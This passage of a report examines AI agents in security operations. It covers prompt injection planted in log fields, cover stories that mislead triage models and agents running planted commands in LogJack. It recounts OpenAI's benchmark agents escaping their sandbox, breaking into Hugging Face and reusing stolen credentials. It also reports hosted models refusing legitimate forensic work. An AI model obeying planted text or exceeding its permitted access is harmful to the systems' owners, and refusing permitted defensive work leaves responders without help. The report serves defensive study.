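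The audit also bears on whether a person can step in while an agent works. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple supervisor program that had accurate information on which machines the attacker held and ordered defenders to restore them. Against the more destructive attacker, only 60% of its orders to KEEP and 36% of those to H-MARL took effect, mostly because the defenders were busy. When the supervisor waited until a defender was free, the scores improved by 173 and 316 points respectively. An analyst whose order to stop or reverse an action failed this way might believe it had worked, so response software should either queue such orders or reject them with a visible error.

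All these results come from one simulator and two trained defenders. Rice and colleagues did not test a language-model defender, so the size of the effect on one is unknown.

### Cleaning up after a real break-in

*SecRespond*, published in July 2026, tests the clean-up on more realistic material. Its designers, mostly at Alibaba, set up ten cloud servers and attacked each one over the network with real techniques, such as guessing passwords or exploiting a known flaw. They then saved a read-only copy of each disk. An agent gets this copy along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and has to report what happened and write a plan for repairing the server.

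Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions could set off alerts. The rest left traces on the disk that an agent would find only if it looked. Security experts listed 280 checkpoints across the ten servers. For each, an agent could earn up to three points for detection (finding the problem, citing evidence and naming the cause) and two for planning (proposing a correct fix and making sure it was complete). Three language models graded the reports, and their scores agreed closely with a human expert's on a sample of 60 checkpoints.

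The test covered 23 models in the same agent software. The table gives four of them.

| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score on both measures, but it refused to work on one of the ten servers for safety reasons, and its averages exclude that server. Every model did better at detection than at planning, and no model found and fixed everything on any server.

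The agents reliably found what the alerts pointed to, such as a running program that mined cryptocurrency. They were much worse at finding what the attacker had hidden to get back in, such as a scheduled task or an extra login key. On average, they earned 75% of the detection points for malicious programs, files and addresses, but only 59% for these hidden ways back in, compared with 2% for a conventional scanner.

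On one of the two Windows servers, the attacker guessed the weak password of a helpdesk account through a remote login open to the internet. The account had few rights but could change the settings of a badly protected system service. The attacker used that service to gain full control, then installed a disguised service and a scheduled task. Seven alerts pointed to the later stages. Nearly every model found the disguised service and the task, and most repair plans dealt with them. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also proposed replacing the helpdesk password and securing the system service. After any of the other repairs, the attacker could have logged in with the same password and taken over the server in the same way.

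On a server that ran its software in containers, the agents almost never planned to check that the company's own application still worked after the clean-up. Many also left the attacker's escape route open, so the company might have lost its application and still been vulnerable.

According to SecRespond, planning scores were low mostly because agents left out steps, and only rarely because they included wrong ones. A written procedure supplied many of the missing steps. The designers took it from a working incident-response team and gave it to some agents, with no details of the ten attacks. With the procedure, GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%, and Claude Opus 4.7's score for planning against hidden ways back in rose from 49% to 75%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on another server, perhaps because it stopped looking once it had finished the procedure.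 A security team could use such a procedure as a minimum and tell the agent to keep searching afterwards.

For the Windows servers, the agent was told that another agent would run its plan unattended on a production machine. The planning agent had to mark each step as automatic, needing approval or blocked, and had to avoid commands that would lock administrators out. A company might divide the work in a similar way, but SecRespond grades only the written plan. A correct command can still fail on a live server, and an attacker who is still connected can undo a repair while it is under way.

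### Harm on live networks

The most direct evidence would be a record of cases in which an agent cut off healthy systems in production, with the damage each caused. Organisations have little reason to publish one, because doing so would embarrass them and their suppliers and help attackers learn what makes an agent shut down a server. If an agent isolates the wrong payment server for twenty minutes, customers see an ordinary outage, and the company may record it as one. The CrowdStrike outage, by contrast, was impossible to hide because it stopped millions of machines at once.

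Staff may not know whether an agent caused a mistake. A log entry for a disabled account can look the same whether an analyst, a playbook or an agent disabled the account, especially if the agent uses an analyst's credentials. For these reasons, the number of published cases is a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen.

A security team can collect better evidence on its own network by recording, for each containment step an agent takes, what stopped working, whether anybody reversed the step and how long that took. The share of reversed steps would still understate the errors, because nobody may notice that an agent has blocked an address the company rarely uses. The team should therefore also investigate a random sample of the steps that nobody reversed. Rice and colleagues used a simulator that shows which machines the attacker holds, so they could calculate that only 45.6% of KEEP's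 restorations were justified. Investigating a random sample is the closest equivalent on a real network.

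## Whether attackers can mislead the defending agents

An attacker may have provoked some of the mistakes that such a check finds. Defence is an unusual setting for a language model because the attacker writes part of what the model reads. A security log records what intruders did, often in text they chose.

An outsider can put almost any text into some of the fields that servers record, without a password. Web servers log the URL a visitor requested and the name the visitor's browser gives for itself. Login pages log the user name someone typed, even if no such user exists. Mail servers keep message headers, and name servers keep the domains people looked up. Text in these fields that is meant to make a model treat it as an instruction is an indirect prompt injection. The same request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it, as Pandey and Bhujang (2026) note in *Poisoning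 the Watchtower*.

A human analyst who reads a note of approval in a log's browser-name field can see that the visitor wrote it, but a model receives the log and its own instructions as one stream of text. According to Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, agents cannot reliably tell evidence they should read from instructions they should follow.

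### Planted text in log entries

Pandey and Bhujang published their measurements in May 2026. They generated 200 log entries for each test condition, 120 of them from attacks such as scanning, password guessing and database injection. They added planted text to one field of each attack entry and gave the entries to GPT-4o mini. The text was of four classes:

- a direct order to disregard earlier instructions
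- a false claim to speak for someone senior in the security team
- an imitation of the format that trusted parts of the system use
- an order made to look like encoded data.

The model had to classify the entry, summarise it or recommend a remedy. An injection succeeded if the model labelled the attack harmless, omitted or downplayed it in the summary, or recommended doing nothing.

The researchers compared four ways of preparing the model. The first had no defence. The second put labels around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third did the same and replaced suspicious phrases. The fourth used the labels and made the model choose from a few fixed answers. Each cell below gives the average success rate over the four classes, followed by the rate for the most successful class.

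| Defence | Classify | Summarise | Recommend a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% (best 68%) | 38% (best 96%) | 21% (best 39%) |
| Labelled fields | 8% (best 17%) | 31% (best 75%) | 13% (best 37%) |
| Labelled and cleaned fields | 11% (best 22%) | 19% (best 35%) | 9% (best 21%) |
| Labelled fields, fixed answers | 12% (best 33%) | 16% (best 38%) | 8% (best 20%) |

The averages understate the risk because an attacker would not use the classes of attack that fail. Text posing as encoded data never worked. Direct orders never worked on classification and succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. Claims of false authority worked best against an undefended classifier, and format imitation worked best against undefended summaries.

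The failed class also serves as a control. The model judged none of those attacks harmless, so it could recognise them. Its errors with the other classes therefore probably came from the planted text.

Summaries are the weakest point because the model has to decide what to mention. Format imitation succeeded 96% of the time, but the summaries never explicitly labelled the attack harmless. They left it out or played it down, so checking only for wrong labels would have missed nearly every case.

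GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, the logs were synthetic, and the attacker had one try and no feedback. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, based on earlier research, predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier, but the real figure was zero. Published success rates go out of date quickly, and attackers can change their methods.

### Newer models and persistent attackers

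In July, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much higher success rates in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. They gave three production models a set of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. The attacks, which aimed to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output, succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Attacks that spread the text over several entries, to get past filters that check one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4% of the time.

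A November test suggests the opposite about instructions, but not about manipulation as a whole. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a 200-person company with systems modelled on Google's published designs. Fixed strings of instructions almost never worked. They made Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, close one extra case, and they made Gemini 4 close no extra cases.

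Canale then had another model fill the fields an attacker could control with false but plausible explanations for the activity. That model saw only the verdict and could try again, up to eight times against flash-lite and four times against Gemini 4.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the attacker could target | 46 | 28 |
| Closed by the model with no planted text | 19 | 4 |
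| Of the rest, closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Of the rest, closed after all attempts | 56% | 17% |
| The same, with limits on what the model may close | 30% | 8% |

Flash-lite closed about 34 of the 46 attacks, more than half of them without any manipulation. Gemini 4, the newer model, closed about 8 of 28. Cover stories misled it less often, but roughly one in six still worked.

Canale had told the models to treat every field as untrusted data. This does little against a cover story, because a cover story contains a factual claim rather than instructions. For the payroll account, a planted note about a rescheduled backup would look just like one an honest colleague might have left.

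A real intruder seldom sees the agent's verdict, so the rates after one attempt are probably closer to what an outsider could achieve. But intruders can notice whether a stolen account still works, and could practise beforehand on a copy of the same product.

Cover stories also work in malware. *ALIBI* (2026) added them to finished program files, without changing what the programs did, to mislead language models that help analysts judge suspicious files. The same changes got 10 of 39 files past Windows Defender, which had detected all 39 before.

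Researchers have mostly tested single models this way. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's Salesforce poster at DEF CON 34, describes tests on agents connected to a production SIEM. It lists suppressed detections among the possible effects but gives no rates. AIDA, the three-agent triage team, might be vulnerable because its Judge may dismiss an alert if the evidence explains the activity as harmless, and a cover story provides such an explanation. A false entry in the shared ledger would reach all three agents.

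### Flooding the team with false alarms

An attacker may also try to bury one real alert under thousands of others. Karanjai and colleagues included causing false alarms among their goals, so planted text can probably create them. Whether a flood of alerts would overwhelm a team of agents is still debated.

Agents can judge a large number of extra alerts faster than people can. If an analyst takes ten minutes to judge an alert, 10,000 extra alerts would take about 1,670 hours. At its measured speed and cost, one copy of AIDA would need about 35 hours and $1,100, and several copies could share the work.

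The advantage disappears if the agents are right to escalate the alerts. A noisy scan of a company's website is real hostile activity, and one such scan produced nearly all the attack alerts in AIDA's main test. If an agent escalates each alert separately, analysts receive so many that they may overlook a single one about stolen administrator rights. Software can prevent this by merging related alerts into one incident. Canale says his system would need this feature on a realistic network, but he did not build it.

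His measurements of ordinary noise show how much a flood could matter. When he made the simulated company ten times larger, the share of attacks that one of his systems found while limited to ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%.

Noise can also weaken a detection rule itself. Canale's recommended system gives a rule less weight the more often it fires, so one that fires ten times a day counts for half its score. When simulated staff installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the system's detection rate for attacks that used a new malicious program fell from 70% to 5%. A separate scan of each program file caught 95% of these attacks but raised two to five false alarms a day. Canale did not test an attacker who created noise deliberately.

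### Provoking the agents to shut down healthy systems

Someone who can fake the signs of an intrusion on a shop's payment server might take the shop offline without breaking in, because the defending agent would respond by isolating the server. This is a risk mainly where agents act without approval. None of the studies here measured how often an outsider could cause this, but they did measure parts of the problem.

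In Canale's simulation, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks at a median of 8.9 minutes, while a person who reviewed every alert stopped 32 at a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity that resembled an attack. Nobody was trying to provoke these errors, so somebody who deliberately imitated an attack could probably cause them more often.

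*HunterAgent* (2026) tests a system that reconstructs an attacker's steps against deliberate false trails. In a test where the attacker had already wiped 30% of the records, adding forged network records equal to 5% of a day's volume reduced the system's precision from 90.4% to 81.7%, so the share of its findings that were wrong nearly doubled. Its recall barely changed. The forger needs a way to write into the monitoring data, which an outsider could not easily get but an intruder who is already inside might have. The intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 also left misleading evidence.

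Automatic defenders trained by reinforcement learning have the same weakness. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, cites two earlier studies in which attackers influenced these defenders by tampering with telemetry, after partly compromising the network.

Attackers can make a warning sign less reliable by faking it. Suppose a sign appears on payment servers ten times a year, and nine of those cases are real intrusions. That 90% rate is well above the 33% threshold for isolating the server in the earlier example. If attackers learn to fake the sign and do so 20 times a year, only 9 cases in 30, or 30%, are real, and an agent should no longer act on that sign alone. The agent will keep acting on it until someone has investigated enough of the fakes to correct the estimate.

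### Taking over the agent's tools and credentials

Planted text can do much more harm when the agent reading it can run commands. *LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) tested eight models as assistants that read cloud logs and fix faults. Shah planted commands in 32 realistic log records and ran each record five times per model. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect. Another ten records contained ordinary faults and no attack. These are the results for five of the models when the prompt allowed them to investigate and fix problems.

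| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% |

In trials with planted text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection 72% of the time and never ran a planted command, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 19% of them. It ran none in trials with harmless records, so the planted text evidently influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as likely to run a dangerous command on harmless records as on records with planted text, so the attack may have had little effect on its commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted command as suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part and ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

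Shah tested debugging assistants with broad permissions and calls his results an upper bound for agents with fewer permissions. A security agent that can disable accounts would have a similar problem, since it also reads logs that outsiders write to.

Pasquini and colleagues attacked agents that repair faults in computer systems. They triggered errors that put text in the target's logs giving a plausible cause and a harmful repair. In their demonstration, a GPT-4o agent accepted the repair, though such agents usually flagged ordinary injected instructions as suspicious. The agent also added true details about the server that the attacker had not supplied, which would have made the repair more convincing to a person asked to approve it.

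At DEF CON 34 in August 2026, researchers from the company Tenet showed that planted error logs could steer agents connected to the commercial services Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. SC Media reports that the logs could lead agents to make harmful changes or run malware, but it gives no success rate.

An attacker who steals the key an agent uses to isolate computers does not need to mislead the model, because the key works for whoever holds it. None of these studies tested such a theft. The short-lived credentials with narrow permissions that the NCSC advises would limit the harm.

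### What the defences cost

**Filtering user-written text.** Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that removes text written by users from telemetry, and report that it blocked their attacks without reducing the agents' normal performance. Such text rarely matters when agents are looking for faults, but in security it may be the only evidence. For example, a database attack can consist entirely of an unusual web address, and if the filter removed the address, the request would look ordinary to the agent. A program could check the raw address for known attack patterns before removing it, but it would miss new ones. Neither Pasquini and colleagues nor Pandey and Bhujang report how many attacks were missed because of filtering.

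In Shah's test, Microsoft's commercial injection filter caught 1 of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, though both flagged the same texts outside a log. The surrounding timestamps and service names apparently made the texts look like routine records. Karanjai and colleagues did better by combining input filters, stricter instructions and output checks. This cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

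**Separating data from instructions.** In Pandey and Bhujang's test, labelled fields lowered the average attack success rate from 27% to 17%. Labels keep all the evidence and add only a few tokens, but they do not stop cover stories.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes a stricter version that separates the cloud log fields filled by the provider from those filled by the client. The system would link events using only the provider's fields, and the model would receive the client's fields shortened and marked as data. The prototype applies only part of this, in how it links events. The drawback is that the system cannot connect two intrusions whose only common feature is an odd browser name.

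Agents can also compare independent records before trusting a claim. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, suggests testing whether a system's logs, performance figures and recorded request paths agree within a set limit, but notes that related sensors can agree and still be wrong. Requiring agreement would also make agents miss real attacks. In Canale's simulation, 18 of the 26 types of attack left evidence in only one layer of the company's systems, so a second layer could not have confirmed them.

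Restricting the model to fixed answers gave attacks their lowest average success rate in Pandey and Bhujang's test, 12%, but an attack can still lead the model to choose the wrong answer. On classification, attacks that claimed false authority succeeded 33% of the time with fixed answers and 15% when the model had labelled fields and could answer freely.

Limiting the effect of a model's verdict seems more useful. Canale's policy sends any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to analysts. The model may close other alerts only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. In three two-day simulations, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks. Analysts received alerts for 102 of these regardless of the model's verdict, and Gemini 4 judged alerts for the other 25. It kept at least one alert open for each of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

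The attacker with cover stories then tried to hide seven attacks and hid none of them. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each time the system had raised another alert that the attacker could not write to. With only seven attempts, an attacker who succeeded 35% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing every time. In three new simulations the model lost four attacks with no attacker trying to mislead it.

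These limits take some of analysts' time. The confidence rule kept the system from missing four attacks but added 2.5 false alarms a day. Linking alerts kept it from dismissing the targeted attacks, but analysts then opened 4.3 files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 in a simpler system. The confidence rule needs a model whose confidence varies. With a small local model that stated 0.9 on every answer, the system missed 15 of the 25 attacks. Rules about closing alerts can't help when an attack raises no alert, and the system detected only 14 of 81 attacks of types that Canale had left out when he tuned its rules.

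The six agencies suggest using separate agents to read and to act. Shah tested a weaker safeguard, an instruction to investigate but not to fix anything. It cut the rate at which seven of the eight models ran planted commands to 2% of trials or fewer, but Llama 3.3 70B still ran them in 30%. He recommends removing the tools that make changes or requiring a person to confirm each change.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tests a boundary meant to stop untrusted text from authorising an action. A second model, which adapted its attacks to the defence, tried 12 times to get an action authorised and failed each time. The defence blocked 94% of a fixed set of attacks. Neither was a test of security operations.

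Separating the reading agent from the acting component does not by itself reduce detection, because the reading agent still sees everything. It does add a step before containment, and it protects only the actions. If the reading agent reports a false cover story as fact, the acting component will receive no request and the attacker will stay on the network. Separation also does not make a triage agent harder to mislead if the agent's only power is to close alerts.

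## How AI helped and failed the defenders of Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 a language model that sorted telemetry for the model host Hugging Face flagged an intrusion by other AI agents, but nobody on call got a page. When the security team later responded, hosted models refused to help with the investigation. The intruders had also left so much confusing material that the team rebuilt about a third of its systems.

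The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, which the company was running on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents broke through the server that supplied them with software packages and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. On 11 July they uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's processing servers reveal passwords and then run the agents' commands. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of these servers, gained administrator rights over at least one cluster (a group of machines managed together) and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s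 Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

### The alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits its language-model triage with finding the intrusion. The model separated real signals from the daily noise, and the link between several of them revealed the compromise. The link mattered because no single event looked serious. Lee, writing for SANS, describes the early reconnaissance as low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. A triage agent that judges each alert separately, as CORTEX does, could have dismissed them all.

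The next step, alerting a person, failed. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, reports that an AI agent combined signals from the SIEM, from monitoring of running programs and from other layers. The security system then rated the result too low to call anyone, which fits the SANS Institute's account of that weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* partly disagrees, saying that nothing connected the signals while the attack was running. Hugging Face's disclosure supports ZenML on this point. The two summaries may describe the same failure, since a combined alert is of little use if its low severity means nobody sees it.

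Most of the benchmarks described earlier would count this as a success, because the system came to the right verdict. They don't test whether the verdict reached a person in time. ZenML doesn't say whether the language model or a fixed rule set the severity. The remedy depends on which it was, because a team can correct a rule in minutes but would have to test a model's severity ratings on many past incidents.

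Paging an engineer costs little compared with responding late to an intrusion, so the threshold for doing it should be low. Suppose that waking an engineer for nothing costs $500 and responding a day late to a real intrusion costs $500,000. By the earlier formula, C / (C + L), a page is worthwhile if the chance of a real intrusion exceeds about 0.1%. No company would tolerate a thousand false pages for each real one, and tired engineers would start to ignore them. But even at a threshold of 10%, related warnings from several separate monitoring systems would probably justify a page.

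The published times show roughly the harm done by the missed page. The times of the agents' actions come from noze's summary, and the containment steps come from ZenML's.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 02:28 | First recorded action, outside Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents |
| Saturday 11 July, by 19:53 | Full control of one Hugging Face machine | OpenAI's agents |
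| Saturday 11 July, 22:43 | Administrator rights over several clusters, from one stolen credential | OpenAI's agents |
| During the weekend | Alerts at too low a severity, and no page | Hugging Face's monitoring and triage software |
| Monday 13 July, by 14:14 | Way in closed and internal network access cut | Hugging Face's security team |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action | OpenAI's agents |

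The agents therefore had their widest access for up to 39 and a half hours. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert or the first human response, so readers can't tell how many of those hours paging someone would have saved.

On Saturday evening, the agents took nearly three hours to get from control of one machine to administrator rights over several clusters. If an alert had fired at 19:53 and an engineer had answered after 37 minutes, as in the payroll example, the engineer would still have had more than two hours to cut the network. Although the agents worked much faster than people, a person who had to approve the containment could have acted in time.

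Staff can make the wrong decision even after an alert, as OpenAI's handling of the agents shows. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted its staff to scanning inside the research network. They traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity brought the server down on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

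### Cutting off the agents

Hugging Face credits AI with detection and analysis, but people contained the intrusion. According to ZenML, the security team traced it to the program that filled in templates in a dataset's settings. The team shut that program down and cut internal network access. The SANS Institute reports that when security leaders asked at a debrief whether the response had been the standard playbook done faster, the answer was mostly yes.

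The team also had to replace stolen credentials, which would still work after it cleaned the machines. They included a signing key, which services use to check that a login token is genuine. Anyone who holds the key can issue valid tokens, so deleting the agents' programs would not have shut them out. Hugging Face replaced its credentials everywhere, including on clusters that the agents had not entered directly. This was sensible, because on 19 July some of OpenAI's agents regained administrator rights on OpenAI's own network with signing-key material they found in files left by earlier agents. They did not need any program still running there.

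Some outside evidence suggests that the replacement worked. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company to get them revoked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI realised it was investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI had first contacted Hugging Face a few days earlier as a worried customer, on 16 July according to Willison's timeline, made from a conference talk, or on 17 July according to OpenAI's later report.

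Hugging Face was lucky that the agents had worked from a poorly secured application on another company's cloud, because it recovered some of their logs from there while stopping the intrusion. About 28% of the reconstructed actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents ran anything on Hugging Face's servers. A company with only its own logs would have seen little of this early activity and found it harder to understand what it did see.

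### Why hosted models refused to help

To find out what the agents had done, the team first sent the evidence to leading models through their providers' services. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained attack commands, exploit code and the messages that controlled the hijacked servers. A responder who asks a model to decode a malicious command has to send much the same text as an attacker who wants help with it. ZenML names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, and Fortune (2026) also reports that the refusals came from Anthropic's models.

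Models gave such refusals in the SecRespond and SIABench tests too, where a refusal lowers the score. During an intrusion, a refusal delays the response, and the team can't predict which piece of evidence will trigger one. Hugging Face also stresses that no usage policy bound its attacker. OpenAI had reduced its models' cyber refusals for the evaluation, so the same kind of safeguard that hindered the defence was missing on the attacking side.

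Hugging Face doesn't conclude that providers should drop their filters. If a provider relaxed them for anyone who claimed to be investigating an incident, attackers could get around them by making the same claim.

### Forensic work with GLM-5.2

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June, according to Fortune (2026). The team ran the model on its own machines, so no provider could refuse the work, and the attackers' data and the stolen credentials stayed inside the company. It used a quantised version, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory.

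Agents based on the model went through the whole log, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Ordinary searches could not read the stolen data because the intruders had split it into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with XOR, an operation that combines data with a key. Applying XOR again with the same key reverses the scrambling. The key had leaked into the logs, and GLM-5.2 helped to recover both the key and the method.

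Decoding made a large difference because a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. A team that relied on that search might have left the other three quarters valid. Hugging Face's decision to replace everything protected it even where the decoding was incomplete, but a company that replaces only the credentials it knows were stolen depends entirely on the decoding.

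Hugging Face says the analysis took hours where it would usually take days. Nobody did the same work by hand, so this is an estimate, but it is plausible. At one minute per action, reading 17,600 actions would take one person about 37 working days, or a team of ten nearly four. The disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis, but a security company has published one possible check. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 510 files that the company retrieved from two public repositories the agents had used for storage. The files' upload times cover more than eight hours of 11 and 12 July, when the agents were extending their access, so an outside analyst could test the reconstruction of that period against them.

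The team acknowledged at the debrief that it had not evaluated GLM-5.2 for hidden behaviour before relying on it. Running a model locally keeps data in-house, but the model's answers may still be unsound. The SANS Institute advises treating a fallback model as part of the security system and evaluating it in advance. The uneven results of open-weight models in AIDA are another reason to test first.

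For small teams, the SANS Institute suggests renting computing capacity from a provider, approving it before any incident, and using software that can switch between models. Renting is much cheaper than buying hardware, but the attackers' data and any credentials in it would leave the company, so the team would lose one of the two advantages Hugging Face gained.

### Evidence that misled the responders

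The log was hard to read partly because the agents tried thousands of routes that failed, so signs of attempted theft greatly outnumbered signs of actual theft. Failed and successful attempts to read a password can leave similar commands in the log, and the responders had to find out which had worked.

Many agents were also doing the same things at once. OpenAI's report describes agents in separate test runs that repeated one another's break-in methods and shared stolen credentials on a message board. Hugging Face would have seen the same technique on different servers, with different tools, at nearly the same time. The files in the public repositories included dozens of separately named tool families and four systems for controlling hijacked machines, which a responder could easily have taken for the work of several unrelated intruders.

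The code was the hardest thing for responders to interpret. The agents were trying to solve exploit-writing exercises and left pieces of the benchmark on the machines they entered. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem on the incident, reports that responders could not tell these pieces from real rootkits, which are programs that hide in an operating system and keep an attacker in control. An exercise file on a Hugging Face server might be harmless, or an agent might have adapted it and used it there. The log also contained text the agents wrote as they reasoned through their tasks. Lee warns that such an attacker can unintentionally fabricate large amounts of evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists invented log entries, repeated actions and parallel actions among the signs that an attacker is an AI system.

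Unlike the planted text in the previous section, this material could mislead even if nobody meant it to. A defending agent could read an intruder's written claim to have taken over a server and report it as fact, so it needs the same precaution of checking each claim against records that the intruder did not write.

Rebuilding made many of these questions unnecessary. If proving one machine clean takes eight hours and rebuilding it from a trusted copy takes one, a team with 60 suspect machines saves 420 hours by rebuilding them all. It also avoids the risk of mistaking a rootkit for an exercise. But the disks may hold the only record of what the intruder did, so the team should copy them first.

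Lee says Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure for this reason. The 16 July disclosure mentions only rebuilding compromised machines, while ZenML's later summary says the company rebuilt whole core clusters as an extra precaution. The rebuild probably grew as the team learned how little it could trust the evidence.

### What changed afterwards

Hugging Face closed the two flaws in its dataset processing and gave each cluster its own credentials, so that one stolen credential no longer opens several clusters. It also blocked programs in its clusters from reaching the cloud's metadata service, which issues temporary credentials to machines on request and had issued some to the intruders.

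To avoid missing another alert, the company changed its paging so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That change alone would not have been enough, because the weekend's alerts weren't rated high severity. According to ZenML's summary, certain patterns of behaviour now also raise critical-severity alerts. Another tool flags any login token used from an unexpected place.

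The defending team also said it should have had decoys in place, according to the SANS Institute. A decoy can be a fake password that no employee or program ever uses. Any attempt to use it is almost certainly hostile, so no model has to judge how serious the alert is. Lee argues that AI agents can't easily tell decoys from real credentials, and their behaviour in July supports him. On 10 July, the day before the break-in, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had permission to change things on the platform, and passed the credentials to other agents, so it would probably have tried a fake one too.

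Decoys might have given an even earlier warning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI's agents took over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher who found this activity, thinks catching it then could have prevented the July intrusion. There is no evidence that the agents got in during May.

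Security teams may be able to avoid such refusals through the programmes that providers use to control who can use their most capable models for security work. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* names OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its Daybreak programme, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A team would need access before an incident, since it can't count on getting approval while an attacker is inside its network.

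Approved access may not remove every obstacle either. Kassianik and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 models they tested did worse after OpenAI verified their account, for unknown reasons. A team with approved access should therefore test it on real attack commands and malicious files from an old incident and note what the model still refuses. Even if the model refused nothing, the team would be sending it the stolen credentials in the evidence. Hugging Face reported its experience to the providers concerned, but advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready.

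### Why the accounts give different figures

Several published figures seem to conflict, mostly because they measure different things.

| Subject | Figures | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | More than 17,000, 17,613, or about 20,000 | The disclosure rounds down, Hugging Face's replay gives the exact number recovered, and the SANS Institute's figure is approximate |
| Length | Two and a half days, or four and a half | The shorter time covers activity inside Hugging Face, and the longer one starts with the first recorded action elsewhere |
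| Attackers | One agent, or about 1,200 | Hugging Face described the attacker as one agent, while the larger figure counts agents on OpenAI's message board |

The exact count comes from Hugging Face's replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The shorter duration comes from the opening of the technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Not all of those agents necessarily attacked Hugging Face.

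Lee writes that, according to Hugging Face, no user data was taken, but this claim is too strong. Hugging Face's own summary says that the agents accessed five customer datasets, which seem to relate to the benchmark, and OpenAI's report says that they downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Still, the agents seem to have wanted only material related to their tasks.

That narrow aim limits how far the case applies to other intrusions. An attacker who wanted a ransom might have used the same 39 hours to encrypt or delete data, forcing the defenders to restore systems while investigating. A patient thief might have made far fewer attempts, giving the triage model fewer signals to connect. Unlike most organisations, Hugging Face also had the staff and computing hardware to start running a large open-weight model during an incident.

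Almost everything known about the defence comes from the defenders. Redwood Research and the research organisation METR examined the agents' behaviour independently, but their investigation concentrated on OpenAI's side. Hugging Face has been unusually open about its mistakes, which makes its account more credible. The account would be far more useful to other security teams if Hugging Face published every alert from that weekend, with its time and the severity the system assigned. Those teams could then run the alerts through their own triage and see whether anyone would have been paged.

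## Whether human review catches the agents' mistakes

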